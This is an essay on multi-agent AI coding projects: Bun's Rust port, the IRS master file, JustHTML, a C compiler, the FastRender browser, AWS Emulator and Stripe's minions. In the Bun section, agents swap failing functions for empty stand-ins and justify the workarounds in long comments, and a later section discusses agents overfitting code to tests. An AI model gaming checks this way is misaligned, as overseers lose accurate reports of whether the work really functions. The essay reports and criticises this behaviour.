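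Intent no longer requires specialist roles or delegation, and the model decides when to use them. Pang still finds parallel agents worthwhile for work such as translating an app, which breaks into many small, clear tasks. At the same event, David Cramer, a co-founder of the software company Sentry, argued for a single agent with one set of instructions. His agent, Junior, makes more commits than anyone else at the company. It runs in cloud sandboxes and takes requests from all the staff, so in practice many copies of it probably work separately.

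Letting the model decide how many subagents to start seems sensible, at least with a recent model. In the ProgramBench test, Opus 5.5 started between 4 and 13 subagents on four of the ten programs. Three of those programs scored 12.6 to 18.6 points higher than when it worked alone, and the fourth already had a nearly perfect score. It started at most two subagents on each of the other six, and their scores barely changed.

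## Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, a team of 64 agents had to port Bun, the program for running JavaScript, to the language Rust. This job was much more definite than the vague one given to the 80 agents in Anthropic's experiment, who made a bad game. Eleven days after the team started, the new version passed all of Bun's tests. This is McKenzie's main example of a port that went well, and the US tax agency's Individual Master File is his example of one going badly.

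### Why Bun left Zig

Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in a year, in the language Zig. People now download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) gives memory bugs as his main reason for leaving Zig. A program borrows memory from the computer and has to return each piece exactly once. If it doesn't return pieces, it gradually uses up the machine's memory. If it returns a piece twice, or keeps using one it has returned, it can crash or open a security hole. In Zig, the programmer writes a clean-up instruction wherever one is needed. JavaScript cleans up automatically, so Bun has to mix two ways of managing memory. Sumner doesn't blame Zig, and notes that other Zig projects don't have these bugs.

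Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and adds the code to free it. It also rejects ordinary code that uses memory after freeing it, so programmers find many such mistakes before running the program.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to port it, and couldn't fix bugs or add features during that time. He had planned to stay with Zig and adopt stricter coding rules, but first spent a week testing whether an early version of Claude Fable 5 could do the port.

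### How 64 agents divided the work

Sumner describes the steps, and Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, adds how long most of them took:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how common patterns in Zig should look in Rust. Claude wrote the answers into a porting guide. Other agents went through the code and recorded how long each piece of data needs to stay in memory.
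2. The agents tried the method on three files. For each file, one agent translated it, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections.
3. They did the same for all 1,448 files, in about two days. At their fastest they wrote 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet.
4. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors in around 12 hours, mostly while Sumner's team slept.
5. They got Bun to start, then spent about five days on failing tests.

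The reviewing agents saw the changed code but none of the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One of them found code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

The agents passed work along through Git and shared files, such as the porting guide and lists of errors. Sumner doesn't describe them sending each other messages. This is a simpler kind of multiagent coding than Grimm's. It suited the job because the Zig version already determined how the files fitted together, so an agent could translate one file without asking what the other agents were doing.

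The first full attempt still went wrong within two minutes, when agents sharing one copy of the code ran Git commands that set aside or erased each other's unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands. Separate copies for all the agents would have filled the disk, so he made four copies, each shared by 16 agents. The machine later ran out of disk space and crashed several times anyway, and one slow text search could freeze it for minutes. He would probably have needed more or better machines to use many more agents.

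The extra agents also had less to do as the port went on. In an hourly chart Sumner published, about 3,800 of the port's 6,500 commits date from 6 May and only 55 from 10 May, when the agents were probably working through the last failing tests. Those later commits may have been much harder to produce, but they also had to wait for the test machines. Amdahl's law predicts a slowdown like this, because the testing was harder to divide among agents than the translation.

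Even so, the number of agents clearly mattered. If all 64 were busy for the whole 11 days, a single agent would have needed 704 days, or nearly two years, to do the same work. The true figure must be lower, perhaps by a lot, but it would probably still be months, and Sumner could not have held up Bun's development for that long. This makes the port better evidence for McKenzie's title than most of his other examples, which one agent at a time could have produced.

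Sumner's work was close to what McKenzie recommends. He watched the agents' output and, when something went wrong, had Claude change the instructions instead of correcting the code himself. At one point the agents were replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped within a few hours. Kling was much more hands-on in his port for Ladybird, which took hundreds of small prompts.

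He still checked the porting guide himself and read a lot of the Rust side by side with the Zig. He had also done a port before, since Bun began as his line-by-line port of another tool from Go to Zig. Orosz thinks other companies could repeat the process if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and money to spend on tokens without knowing how well the port will work.

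### Tests, cost and defects

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variety of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on the old version and the new one. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million individual checks. In the first run on Bun's shared test machines, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 failed, and a day and a half after that every test passed on Linux. The tests then passed on the other operating systems. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, and merged the port on 14 May. He reports that the team skipped or deleted no tests.

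The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents for each line of Zig. About 92% of the input was repeated text, billed at the discounted rate. Tom Lockwood points out that the total leaves out the test machines and the staff, so $165,000 was surely not the whole cost. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) guessed that if the work was still costing $10,000 a day, the bill would be approaching $800,000 by late July. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real daily figure.

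By 8 July the team knew of 19 things that the port had broken, and had fixed them all. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, programmers use an "assert" to check that something is true while a program runs. Zig runs the code inside an assert in every version of the program, but the agents chose a Rust equivalent that runs only in the developers' version. One assert in Bun also added a file to a list that its development server needed, so the released version skipped that step.

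In another, simpler mistake, an agent wrote 64 as a temporary value where the Zig code had 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects.

The port also did much of what Sumner wanted. By July, the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs that he could reproduce in the last Zig version. In one test, he had Bun package the same small project 2,000 times without restarting. The Zig version ended up using 6.7 gigabytes of memory, while the Rust version levelled off at 0.6. However, about 4% of the new code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't make all its usual checks. Most of these blocks are single lines that deal with parts of Bun written in C or C++.

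### Criticism and Anthropic's ownership

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works there. McKenzie accepts that some people may discount the port because Bun "has been attracted into the labs' economic gravity well". Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is one of them. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he writes that Sumner's post reads almost as if a trillion-dollar company's marketing department had a large financial stake in it.

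Kelley's best objection is to ask why tests that missed so many bugs in Zig would be enough to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. The 19 regressions show that they weren't. But the tests were meant only to check that the new version behaved like the old one, and Sumner was relying on Rust's compiler to deal with memory bugs. Calling the code "unreviewed" is fair only if it means that no person read all of it.

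Kelley also says Bun's team could have achieved the 2% to 5% speed gain without leaving Zig, and that much of the reduction in file size had nothing to do with Rust. Sumner's account partly supports the claim about size. The two contradict each other on whether the team fuzzed the Zig version, meaning fed it large amounts of generated input to find crashes. Sumner's company gave the Zig foundation $60,000 a year until the donation stopped after Anthropic bought Bun, but Kelley says he was delighted to see Bun go.

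Users' more practical complaint was that the finished port had not been released. Bun released its last Zig version on 12 May, and by 27 July Lockwood had counted 11 weeks without a stable release. Over 18 days in July, the number of open pull requests from Bun's coding bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475. At 40 minutes of testing each, merging them one by one would have taken more than two months. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists missed release dates, counts over 5,000 open pull requests and compares the rewrite to "an Anthropic ad".

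Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release fixes more than 2,900 issues and adds many features, so the port can't account for the whole delay. Claude Code had been using the Rust version since 17 June. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) reports finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

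Later reports suggest ordinary upkeep rather than a disaster. In October, Sumner announced fixes for another 166 issues in *Bun v1.4.3* (2026). In *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), the Japanese programmer エンジニアノート describes moving two projects from Bun 1.3 to 1.4. Four things broke, but all needed only small edits, and some may have been deliberate changes.

Because Anthropic owns Bun, Sumner had an unreleased model and a very large supply of tokens, which few open-source projects could afford. The example was also likely selected for its success, since Anthropic would have had little reason to publicise a failed port. But anyone can install Bun and see whether it works, so readers have to take much less on trust than with Grimm.

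### Changing language more than once

Sumner writes that, until recently, a project like Bun could choose its language only once. On the day of the merge, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto drew a stronger conclusion in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted. He argued that languages "used to be LOCK IN" but that Bun could now be rewritten in almost any language within a week or two, and he called Rust expendable.

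A week or two is too optimistic, given that Bun's users waited until August. Still, the cost has fallen a lot. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, Sumner's three engineers would have cost $600,000, and a year without new features might have hurt Bun more than that expense. A second port should also be easier to plan, because the tests don't depend on Rust and the team knows what went wrong the first time. The same approach works on smaller programs. Willison ported the HTML parser JustHTML to another language in hours.

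Cheap ports also make choosing the wrong language less serious. A company can pick the language its current staff know and change later, but only if it maintains a good test suite. The program's maintainers still have to learn the new language. Bun's team avoided much of that learning by having the agents write Rust that closely resembles the old Zig, but the team now has to tidy it into more natural Rust.

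### Does a shorter port have less to chase?

McKenzie favors a fast port because the old code keeps changing while the port is underway. For example, if 1% of the old code changes each month, a year-long port has to incorporate changes to about 12% of it, compared with about 0.5% for a two-week port.

The effect gets worse as changes come faster, because the old system keeps changing while the team catches up. Suppose the team can port a share *r* of the original code each month, and other people change a share *c*. The port is finished after *T* months, when the team has done the original work plus all the changes:

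rT = 1 + cT, so T = 1 / (r − c)

A port that would take a team 12 months if the code stayed the same takes 13.6 months if 1% of the code changes each month, and 23 months if 4% does. At 8.3% a month or more, the team never finishes. A two-week port takes only about seven hours longer at 4% a month. Orosz describes a typical rewrite that goes from nine months to 18, which by this formula means new work arrives half as fast as the team can port the old.

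The argument is sound and gives a good reason to use many agents when the work divides easily, but in Bun's case it covers only the 11 days before the merge. After that, the Zig version no longer mattered, because all development had moved to Rust. But users went 100 days between stable releases, while the longest earlier gap Lockwood found was six weeks. Sumner had wanted to avoid a year without improvements for users. He avoided most of that wait, but the port, though very fast, was followed by a long period of checking and repair.

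### The Individual Master File

The IRS's central record of taxpayers dates from the 1960s, and parts of it are in COBOL and assembly language, which few programmers now learn. McKenzie links a series of audits, from a 2001 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to a 2025 one by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). TIGTA's *Inflation Reduction Act* (2025) and GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) together give these target dates:

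| Plan | Target | What happened |
| :- | :- | :- |
| First replacement, for $66 million | 2001 | IRS stopped work in 2009 |
| An important stage of the second replacement | 2014 | IRS moved it to 2023 |
| Full replacement, as of 2021 | 2030 | IRS later planned to finish sooner |
| Full replacement, as of September 2024 | Fiscal year 2028 | IRS paused work in March 2025 |

McKenzie writes that the IRS appears to have given up on 2030, and links the TIGTA report, which doesn't mention a 2030 target for the file. The IRS had instead brought the date forward. Nextgov's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024) described 2028 as an optimistic date, and quoted a GAO director who recalled that the IRS hadn't been sure, not long before, that it could finish by 2030.

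Then the new administration paused the work. In June 2025 the IRS showed GAO a draft plan to replace its 23 modernisation programmes with nine initiatives. TIGTA describes all nine, and replacing the master file isn't one of them. One would give other systems a consistent way to reach the core ones, which might make it easier to keep the old file. The IRS (2026) still called the file a core tax processing system in a privacy assessment that it approved on 7 May, while the agents were porting Bun. So the IRS seems to have no current target date for replacing the file, and McKenzie is roughly right about the outcome, but before the pause the IRS had already moved its target from 2030 to an earlier date.

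The file does drift, since Congress keeps changing tax law. GAO reports that the IRS had to put new tax provisions in place for the 2026 filing season with fewer staff. But the auditors mostly give other reasons for the delays, including budget cuts, poor work by contractors and several changes of plan by the IRS. A shorter project would help with these too, because it would go through fewer budgets and changes of leadership. This may be a better argument for speed at the IRS than the one McKenzie makes.

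The IRS is also attempting something harder than a port. The old system processes accounts in batches, and the replacement is supposed to handle each account in real time, according to TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025). Sumner made his job easier by keeping Bun's design and leaving improvements for later. The IRS could try the same thing with agents, but it would then have a batch system in a newer language and would still need to redesign it.

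### What a faster port would leave to do

Bun had a million checks that worked in any language. The IRS could make something similar for the master file by running past tax returns through the old and new systems and comparing every balance and refund. That would test common cases well, but rare ones only if they appear in the returns. The test would also use the old system's answers as the standard, so a wrong penalty could carry over undetected, just as Bun's agents copied a counting mistake from the Zig code.

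Telling a mistake from an intentional rule requires knowing what the program is supposed to do, and some of that may not be written down. GAO warned in 2018 that a shortage of staff with critical skills put the IRS's old systems at risk. In February 2025 the IRS lost 450 people from its technology unit. An agent can work out what an odd piece of code does, but it may not be able to learn why the code is there if the people who knew have left.

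Bun keeps no permanent records of its own, so a user who dislikes version 1.4 can usually go back to 1.3. The IRS would have to move decades of accounts without losing anything and keep every connected system working. More than 60,000 employees a day use one of those systems, which reads the master files and writes changes back to them, according to the Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. The tax calendar also limits how fast the IRS can switch. In 2024 the IRS postponed its move to a new processing engine until after the next filing season, a delay that could cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). Even if agents finished the code in two weeks, the IRS might still have to wait months to use it.

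TIGTA found that the IRS had built the wrong requirements into the software that shares tax information with the Department of Education for student aid, and so had sent it incorrect data. Agents would have written that software faster, but with the same wrong requirements. The IRS pays out more than $640 billion in refunds a year, so a mistake affecting 0.1% of that money would involve more than $640 million. Some taxpayers would sue, and the IRS would have to explain in court how its software had reached each figure.

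## Software built by agents against existing tests

McKenzie thinks agents are exceptionally good at building software that a test suite implies. Bun's agents had both a test suite and a finished program to translate. If McKenzie is right, agents could sometimes work from the tests alone. His example, a web page parser called JustHTML, supports this, but its author probably used one agent at a time. Much larger groups of agents have since written a C compiler, a web browser and an imitation of Amazon's cloud, with mixed results.

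### A parser built to pass 8,500 tests

A parser reads the text of a web page and works out its structure. This is hard mainly because many pages contain mistakes. In `<b>one<p>two</b>three</p>`, for example, the bold text starts before the paragraph and ends in the middle of it. Under the HTML5 standard, a parser should put "one" in bold, then make a paragraph with "two" in bold and "three" in plain text. A public collection called html5lib-tests has thousands of awkward examples like this, with the correct structure for each.

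Emil Stenström chose to write a parser because those tests already existed. Stenström, in *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, describes roughly these steps:

1. He asked the agent in his code editor for a very basic parser, which passed less than 1% of the tests.
2. The agent fixed failures until about 30% passed. Stenström then decided that each HTML tag should have its own handler, and the agent reorganised the code that way.
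3. The parser eventually passed every test, but it took three times as long as html5lib, an existing parser already known for being slow.
4. An agent rewrote part of it in Rust, which Stenström doesn't know, and it only just overtook html5lib. He then discovered html5ever, a fast and accurate parser in Rust, and nearly deleted his project.
5. He threw the code away and started again in Python, using html5ever as a model. The agent went from under 1% to 100% a second time.
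6. He had agents speed up the new version, delete code that no test used, and try to crash the parser with generated pages.

The work took a couple of months of his spare time and produced about 3,000 lines of Python. Stenström mostly writes of "the agent" and never mentions running several at once. He reviewed the code as it went in and made the design decisions, so he had hardly fired himself in McKenzie's sense. But he says he still doesn't properly know HTML5. He didn't have to work out what a correct parser does, because the people who wrote the standard and its tests had already done so.

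*I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025) describes a port done in a single Codex session in December 2025. Willison asked the agent for a written plan, then for a version that could parse one simple page, and then told it to "do the rest" and went out to buy a Christmas tree. About four hours and eight prompts after he began, he had 9,000 lines of JavaScript that passed all the tests except 13, which the agent skipped because they involved scripts. The job used 99 million tokens, nearly all of them repeated text priced at a discount, and would have cost $29.41 at list prices.

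He could leave the house because the agent didn't need him to judge its work. Each failing test gave it something to fix, and it could tell when it had finished. If each prompt took him two minutes to write, which is a guess, he spent about four minutes an hour on the agent. At that rate, one person could look after 15 agents, which supports McKenzie's argument about management. The agent took so little of his time partly because other people had written the tests and Stenström had spent months on the program it was copying.

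### Sharing out failing tests

With enough failing tests, a team of agents can also divide the work without a manager. In early 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. He writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that he used no orchestrator and gave the agents no way to message each other. Each agent had its own copy of the code. Before starting a task, it added a file naming the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another.

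This works well as long as the tests fail for many different reasons. Suppose *b* bugs remain, each causing an equal share of the failures, and *n* agents each pick a failing test at random. On average, the number of different bugs they are working on is

b(1 − (1 − 1/b)ⁿ)

With 40 bugs, 16 agents would work on about 13 of them. With five bugs left, they would work on nearly all five, but about 11 agents would be duplicating another's work. With one bug left, 15 agents would be redundant. Claiming tasks doesn't prevent this, because two tests with different names can fail because of the same bug.

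Carlini's agents ran into this problem when they tried to compile Linux. By then the compiler passed 99% of its test suite, and each agent had been working on compiling a different open-source program. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is one large program, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini's solution was to use GCC, an established C compiler. A new test built most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it didn't, the agent could switch some of them to GCC and try again. By halving the group each time, an agent could find one bad file among 128 in seven builds. Since the agents were testing different files, they could again work on different bugs. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler had built both files in a particular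 pair, and finding those required another technique.

Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback like this. He kept the test output short so that it wouldn't fill the agents' context windows. He added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours running all of them. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks on each change. This work differs from the managing McKenzie describes, in which a person gives agents work and answers their questions.

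After two weeks and just under $20,000, the agents had written 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler could build a working Linux for three types of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It still had to call GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage was 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Programs it compiled were less efficient than those GCC compiled, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but the fixes often broke something else.

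Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) relays a review by Chris Lattner, a compiler expert who created the Swift programming language. Lattner was generally impressed. He thinks design and stewardship become more important as AI automates coding.

Carlini didn't try the project with just one agent for comparison. Sixteen agents working for two weeks did 32 weeks of work, so one agent would have needed at most about seven months, and less if it avoided the duplicated work on Linux. Using sixteen agents very likely saved months, though we don't know whether one agent would have written a better or worse compiler.

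### A browser checked against screenshots

Cursor's web browser experiment in January 2026 used far more agents. Lin says in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor first let agents of equal status coordinate through a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Without locks, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Carlini's agents also claimed tasks without a manager, but they had failing tests to choose from, which probably made it easier to find small, separate pieces of work.

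Cursor then split the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which did them without coordinating with each other. A judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for the browser, FastRender. In Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin says the number of agents peaked at about 2,000, with around 300 on each machine.

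The agents had copies of the official web standards to guide them. They could also compare screenshots of FastRender's pages with correct ones, and the Rust compiler caught some of their mistakes. These are weaker guides than a test collection like html5lib-tests. An agent has to interpret a standard, and it can't tell from a screenshot which of a million lines of code misplaced a menu.

Lin let agents commit code with small errors, even code that didn't compile, because requiring perfect commits would have held up the other agents. He says the errors stayed at a steady rate because agents soon fixed them. This may partly explain the dispute that followed. On 16 January, emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) complained that Cursor had provided no working commit, build instructions or reproducible demo, and that the code was nowhere near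 compiling. A week later, Willison had tried FastRender himself, and Lin had shown him GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN loading a little slowly. A version of the browser did work, but the complaint about Cursor's announcement was fair when it appeared.

The other argument was about how much of the browser the agents had written. Cursor's chief executive had described a rendering engine built "from-scratch", with its own HTML parsing and a custom JavaScript engine. The Hacker News commenter nindalf looked at the list of components and found an existing JavaScript engine and an existing HTML parser, html5ever, which Stenström had used as a model.

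Lin told Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. One agent had added QuickJS, a ready-made JavaScript engine, to avoid waiting for the agents that were building one. Agents had also copied in and modified Taffy, a library that arranges elements on a page. "From-scratch" was therefore misleading, though the borrowed parts don't make the whole browser a copy, as nindalf suggested. JavaScript was off in the demo because an agent had disabled it while work on the engine continued.

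The critic behind emsh.cat, also known as embedding-shapes, then built a browser with one Codex agent. Willison (2026), who was really impressed, reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the project took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in FastRender. The browser displays HTML and CSS (the language for a page's appearance) and uses no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system for text and images.

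This isn't a controlled comparison. A person steered the single agent, whereas nobody could steer Cursor's agents once a run had started. The FastRender project was also aimed at a much larger part of a browser, and Lin wanted to study the agents rather than produce a browser people would use. Still, the swarm used an extraordinary number of tokens. A screenshot in Willison's interview shows that one group of agents working on CSS had used 13.4 billion tokens in 46 hours. It had finished 232 tasks and started another 111, an average of about 40 million tokens per task. Building Willison's whole JavaScript parser took about as many tokens as two or three of those tasks.

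Fortune (2026) described the results as buggy and incomplete, and such swarms as not ready for business use. On Hacker News, polyglotfacto argued that an expert in web standards should have drafted the architecture. Willison initially saw FastRender as the first real example of thousands of agents doing something that couldn't be done another way. After the one-agent browser appeared, he told another commenter that he was still waiting for "concrete evidence" that swarms are worthwhile.

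### Using the original as the test

Amazon's AWS Emulator, released on 11 November 2026, is stronger evidence. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, which rents out storage, databases and other computing services. The emulator imitates more than 200 of these services on a programmer's own computer, so people and coding agents can test their programs without an AWS account.

*How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes a project inspired by Carlini's compiler. Goldberg reasoned that agents could copy a system if they had a precise description of it and a working original. AWS publishes descriptions of its services' operations, and AWS itself is the working original. He gave Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, three instructions: write tests, correct them until they pass on the real AWS, and build an imitation that passes the same tests.

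*AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code* (Sivasubramanian, 2026) gives an example from Simple Queue Service, which lets programs leave messages for one another. When a program receives a message, the service hides it from other readers for a set time. An agent could write a test that receives a message and checks that a second reader finds nothing until the time is up. If the agent has misunderstood the rule, the test fails on the real AWS and the agent corrects it. Once the test passes there, the agents work on the emulator until the test passes on it too.

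With this method, the agents can write new tests whenever they need them and check each one against the real AWS. Stenström had only the test cases that somebody had already written.

Kiro produced a passable version of the queue service in 15 minutes, and Goldberg had it build the rest of AWS over a weekend. At that rate, one agent could build 200 services in 50 hours, so the weekend's work may not have needed more than one. Goldberg's colleagues began using the prototype on Monday, but he says that turning it into a robust product took "serious engineering effort", particularly on guardrails for the agents. Thousands of agents worked on the product, and his team neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

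Willison reports 29,684 commits in the project's first three weeks, or about one a minute. FastRender also had nearly 30,000, so the number alone isn't very informative. The emulator's work was easier to divide among agents, though, because a change to the queue service will rarely break a database service. Hundreds of agents can therefore work on different services with little need to communicate. *AWS Emulator 讓測試更快，但不會替你證明「像 AWS」* (ryanvale, 2026), a Chinese post on what the emulator can and can't prove, describes one group of agents testing scenarios on AWS while another replays them on the emulator to find differences.

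Agents that decompile a game can also check their work against the original. Decompiling turns the finished game's machine code back into source code that programmers can read. A common method is to compile the recovered code and compare the result with the original, one function at a time. In October 2026, a team of three worker agents and a reviewer had decompiled roughly 80% of a game after using about 500 billion tokens. The remaining 20% may be the hardest part if the agents put off the functions they couldn't match.

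Willison's parser session used about 25 million tokens an hour. If each of the four agents worked at that rate, they would take about seven months to use 500 billion tokens. They may have run for a long time, worked much faster, or started subagents. That many tokens would cost about $150,000 at the average price per token in Willison's session, or $4.7 million at the average price in Carlini's project. Much of that gap probably comes from how each project counted repeated text.

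### The projects compared

| Software | Agents at once | Time | Cost | Main test | Result | Known faults |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| JustHTML | Probably one | A couple of months, part-time | Unknown | html5lib-tests | Passes all | Slow; crashes, since fixed |
| JavaScript port | One | About 4 hours | $29 at list prices | html5lib-tests | Passes all but 13 skipped | Scripted cases untested |
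| C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Compiler test suites, then comparison with GCC | Builds Linux; passes 99% of most suites | Inefficient output; still needs GCC for some steps |
| FastRender | About 2,000 at peak | About a week | Trillions of tokens | Web standards and screenshots | Loads some real pages | JavaScript off; buggy and incomplete |
| AWS Emulator | Unknown; thousands in total | A weekend for the prototype, then at least three weeks | Unknown | The real AWS | Imitates over 200 services | Uneven coverage; lacks AWS's security controls |
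| Game decompilation | Four | Unknown | About 500 billion tokens | Probably the original machine code | Roughly 80% | Unfinished |

The quality of the tests seems to matter more than the number of agents. The largest known group of agents worked to the vaguest standard and produced the least satisfactory product. But a browser is much harder to build than a parser, and the projects used different models, so the table doesn't show which of these caused the difference.

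### What the tests leave out

Agents working towards a test suite have little reason to improve anything it doesn't measure. The HTML tests, for instance, don't measure speed. *swift-justhtml* (Willison, 2025) lists how long several parsers took on the same benchmark. The JavaScript port took 1.0 seconds, a later port to Swift took 1.3, and JustHTML took 4.2, though all three pass the HTML tests. The older html5ever took 0.3 seconds. Stenström's agents made no progress on speed until he gave them a separate speed test with 100,000 popular web pages.

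The tests also missed crashes. Stenström had told the agent to remove any code that the tests never ran, assuming that the tests covered everything important. This cut one part of the parser from 786 lines to 453 and made it faster. He then worried that he had removed too much and asked for a fuzzer, which crashed the parser. The agent fixed each crash and added a test for it, until the parser got through 3 million generated pages. ikyle.me's *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift* describes the same sequence of a perfect score followed by crashes under fuzzing.

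Deleting untested code is reasonable for a parser with thousands of tests and a public standard, but it would be reckless in most company software. If a payroll program has an untested rule for employees who retire on 29 February, an agent following Stenström's instruction would delete the rule, and every test would still pass.

AWS Emulator has similar gaps. AWS warns that it doesn't reproduce the real cloud's security controls, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Launches AI-Built Emulator for Local Cloud Application Testing* (2026), so a program could read a file on a laptop but be refused permission on AWS. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026) also reports limits on regions (the places where AWS runs its services) and on how the emulator stores data. In an early trial, *AWS Emulator, hands-on* (patricet, 2026) found that 66 of 72 checks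 passed, but that Terraform, a popular tool for setting up cloud services, still had problems.

These faults can spread, because coding agents will use the emulator to test other programs. If it accepts a request that AWS would reject, an agent may build a whole feature around that request and see every test pass. Sivasubramanian recalls a milder version of this problem from about twenty years ago, when his team tested an Amazon service in a simulation. They removed most of the timing bugs, but found different bugs when they ran the service on real servers. Programmers who use the emulator will still need to test on AWS before they release anything, though they should need to do so less often.

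Agents can also fit their code to the tests too closely. A parser that stored the 8,500 expected answers and looked them up would get a perfect score but fail on almost every real page. There is no sign that any of these projects did this, but an agent can overfit to a lesser degree by adding a special case for whichever test is failing. Carlini warns that unless the tests are nearly perfect, Claude will "solve the wrong problem".

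The usual protection is to check the software on material the agents didn't have while writing it. Compiling real programs such as SQLite was partly such a check for the C compiler, since it's hard to compile a large program correctly by accident, but the agents could keep trying until they succeeded. Parsers can be checked this way by fuzzing.

The emulator's agents can keep writing new tests, which makes it harder to fit the code to a fixed list. But the agents write the code and also choose what to test. Checking against the real AWS will catch a test that expects the wrong answer, but not a missing one, so outside trials like patricet's are useful even with only 72 checks.

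## Who checks the code at Stripe, StrongDM and Spawn

At Stripe, McKenzie's main example of serious engineering with agents, people still review every change that an agent writes on its own. StrongDM, a security company, has banned such review and relies on hidden test scenarios instead. Spawn, a game company, lets agents change its live product directly, releases new code every hour and undoes whatever breaks. StrongDM's and Spawn's methods matter for McKenzie's argument because nobody can read code as fast as a hundred agents write it.

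### One task at Stripe

Stripe calls its unattended agents minions. In Stripe's *Minions*, the engineer Alistair Gray explains how they work. A typical task goes like this:

1. An engineer tags the minion app in a Slack conversation about a change. The minion can read the whole conversation, and Stripe's software looks up the documents and tickets it links to.
2. The minion gets a devbox of its own, ready within 10 seconds. The machine can't reach the internet or Stripe's live systems, so the minion can run commands without asking permission.
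3. The minion writes the change. A fixed program called a blueprint sets the order of the steps. In some steps the minion works as it sees fit. Others, such as checking the code's style and uploading it, are ordinary code, so the minion can't skip them.
4. Stripe's test machines pick the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million. If some fail and have no automatic fix, the minion gets one more try. After the second round, the work goes back to the engineer whether or not it passes.
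5. The engineer looks at the code. If it's good, the engineer opens a pull request and asks a colleague to review it. If it isn't, the engineer can give the minion more instructions or finish the job by hand.

McKenzie writes on Kalzumeus Software that these pull requests are "coded and merged" by autonomous minions. The minions write all the code, but two engineers normally check it before it is merged, and the post he links to says that people review it. Cameron Bernhardt, an engineering manager at Stripe, said the same in a LinkedIn comment that InfoQ (2026) quotes. Stripe is still good evidence that agents can write code for a company that can't tolerate many mistakes, but not that such a company can do without reviewers.

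McKenzie also gives the number as "thousands" a week. The linked post says over a thousand, and the second part of Stripe's *Minions*, from February 2026, gives over 1,300, the latest specific figure. McKenzie is probably right about the current number, because a summary of Gray's talk on 6 May, *Stripe Minions* (Gray, 2026), also says "thousands". Stripe's engineers make many more changes with AI tools that they supervise themselves. According to Stripe's *Developer keynote*, they created over 57,000 pull requests with AI assistance in March, or about 13,000 a week. That is roughly ten times as many as the minions merged per week in February.

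The minions don't seem to communicate. Each has its own machine, and Stripe's posts describe no way for one to message another. Gray thinks people should give agents separate pieces of work, because agents that interfere with each other's changes waste tokens resolving the conflicts. One engineer may have half a dozen devboxes running. Grimm, by contrast, runs up to a hundred Claudes in one devbox, all able to message each other. Stripe's experience therefore supports running agents in parallel, but it is little evidence about teams of agents that communicate.

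### How many agents one reader can keep up with

Suppose 100 agents each open three pull requests a day, and a person needs 20 minutes to read each one. That makes 100 hours of reading every day, or full-time work for more than twelve people. In general, if each agent opens *p* pull requests a day and each takes *m* minutes to read, someone who reads for *h* hours can keep up with

n = 60h / (pm)

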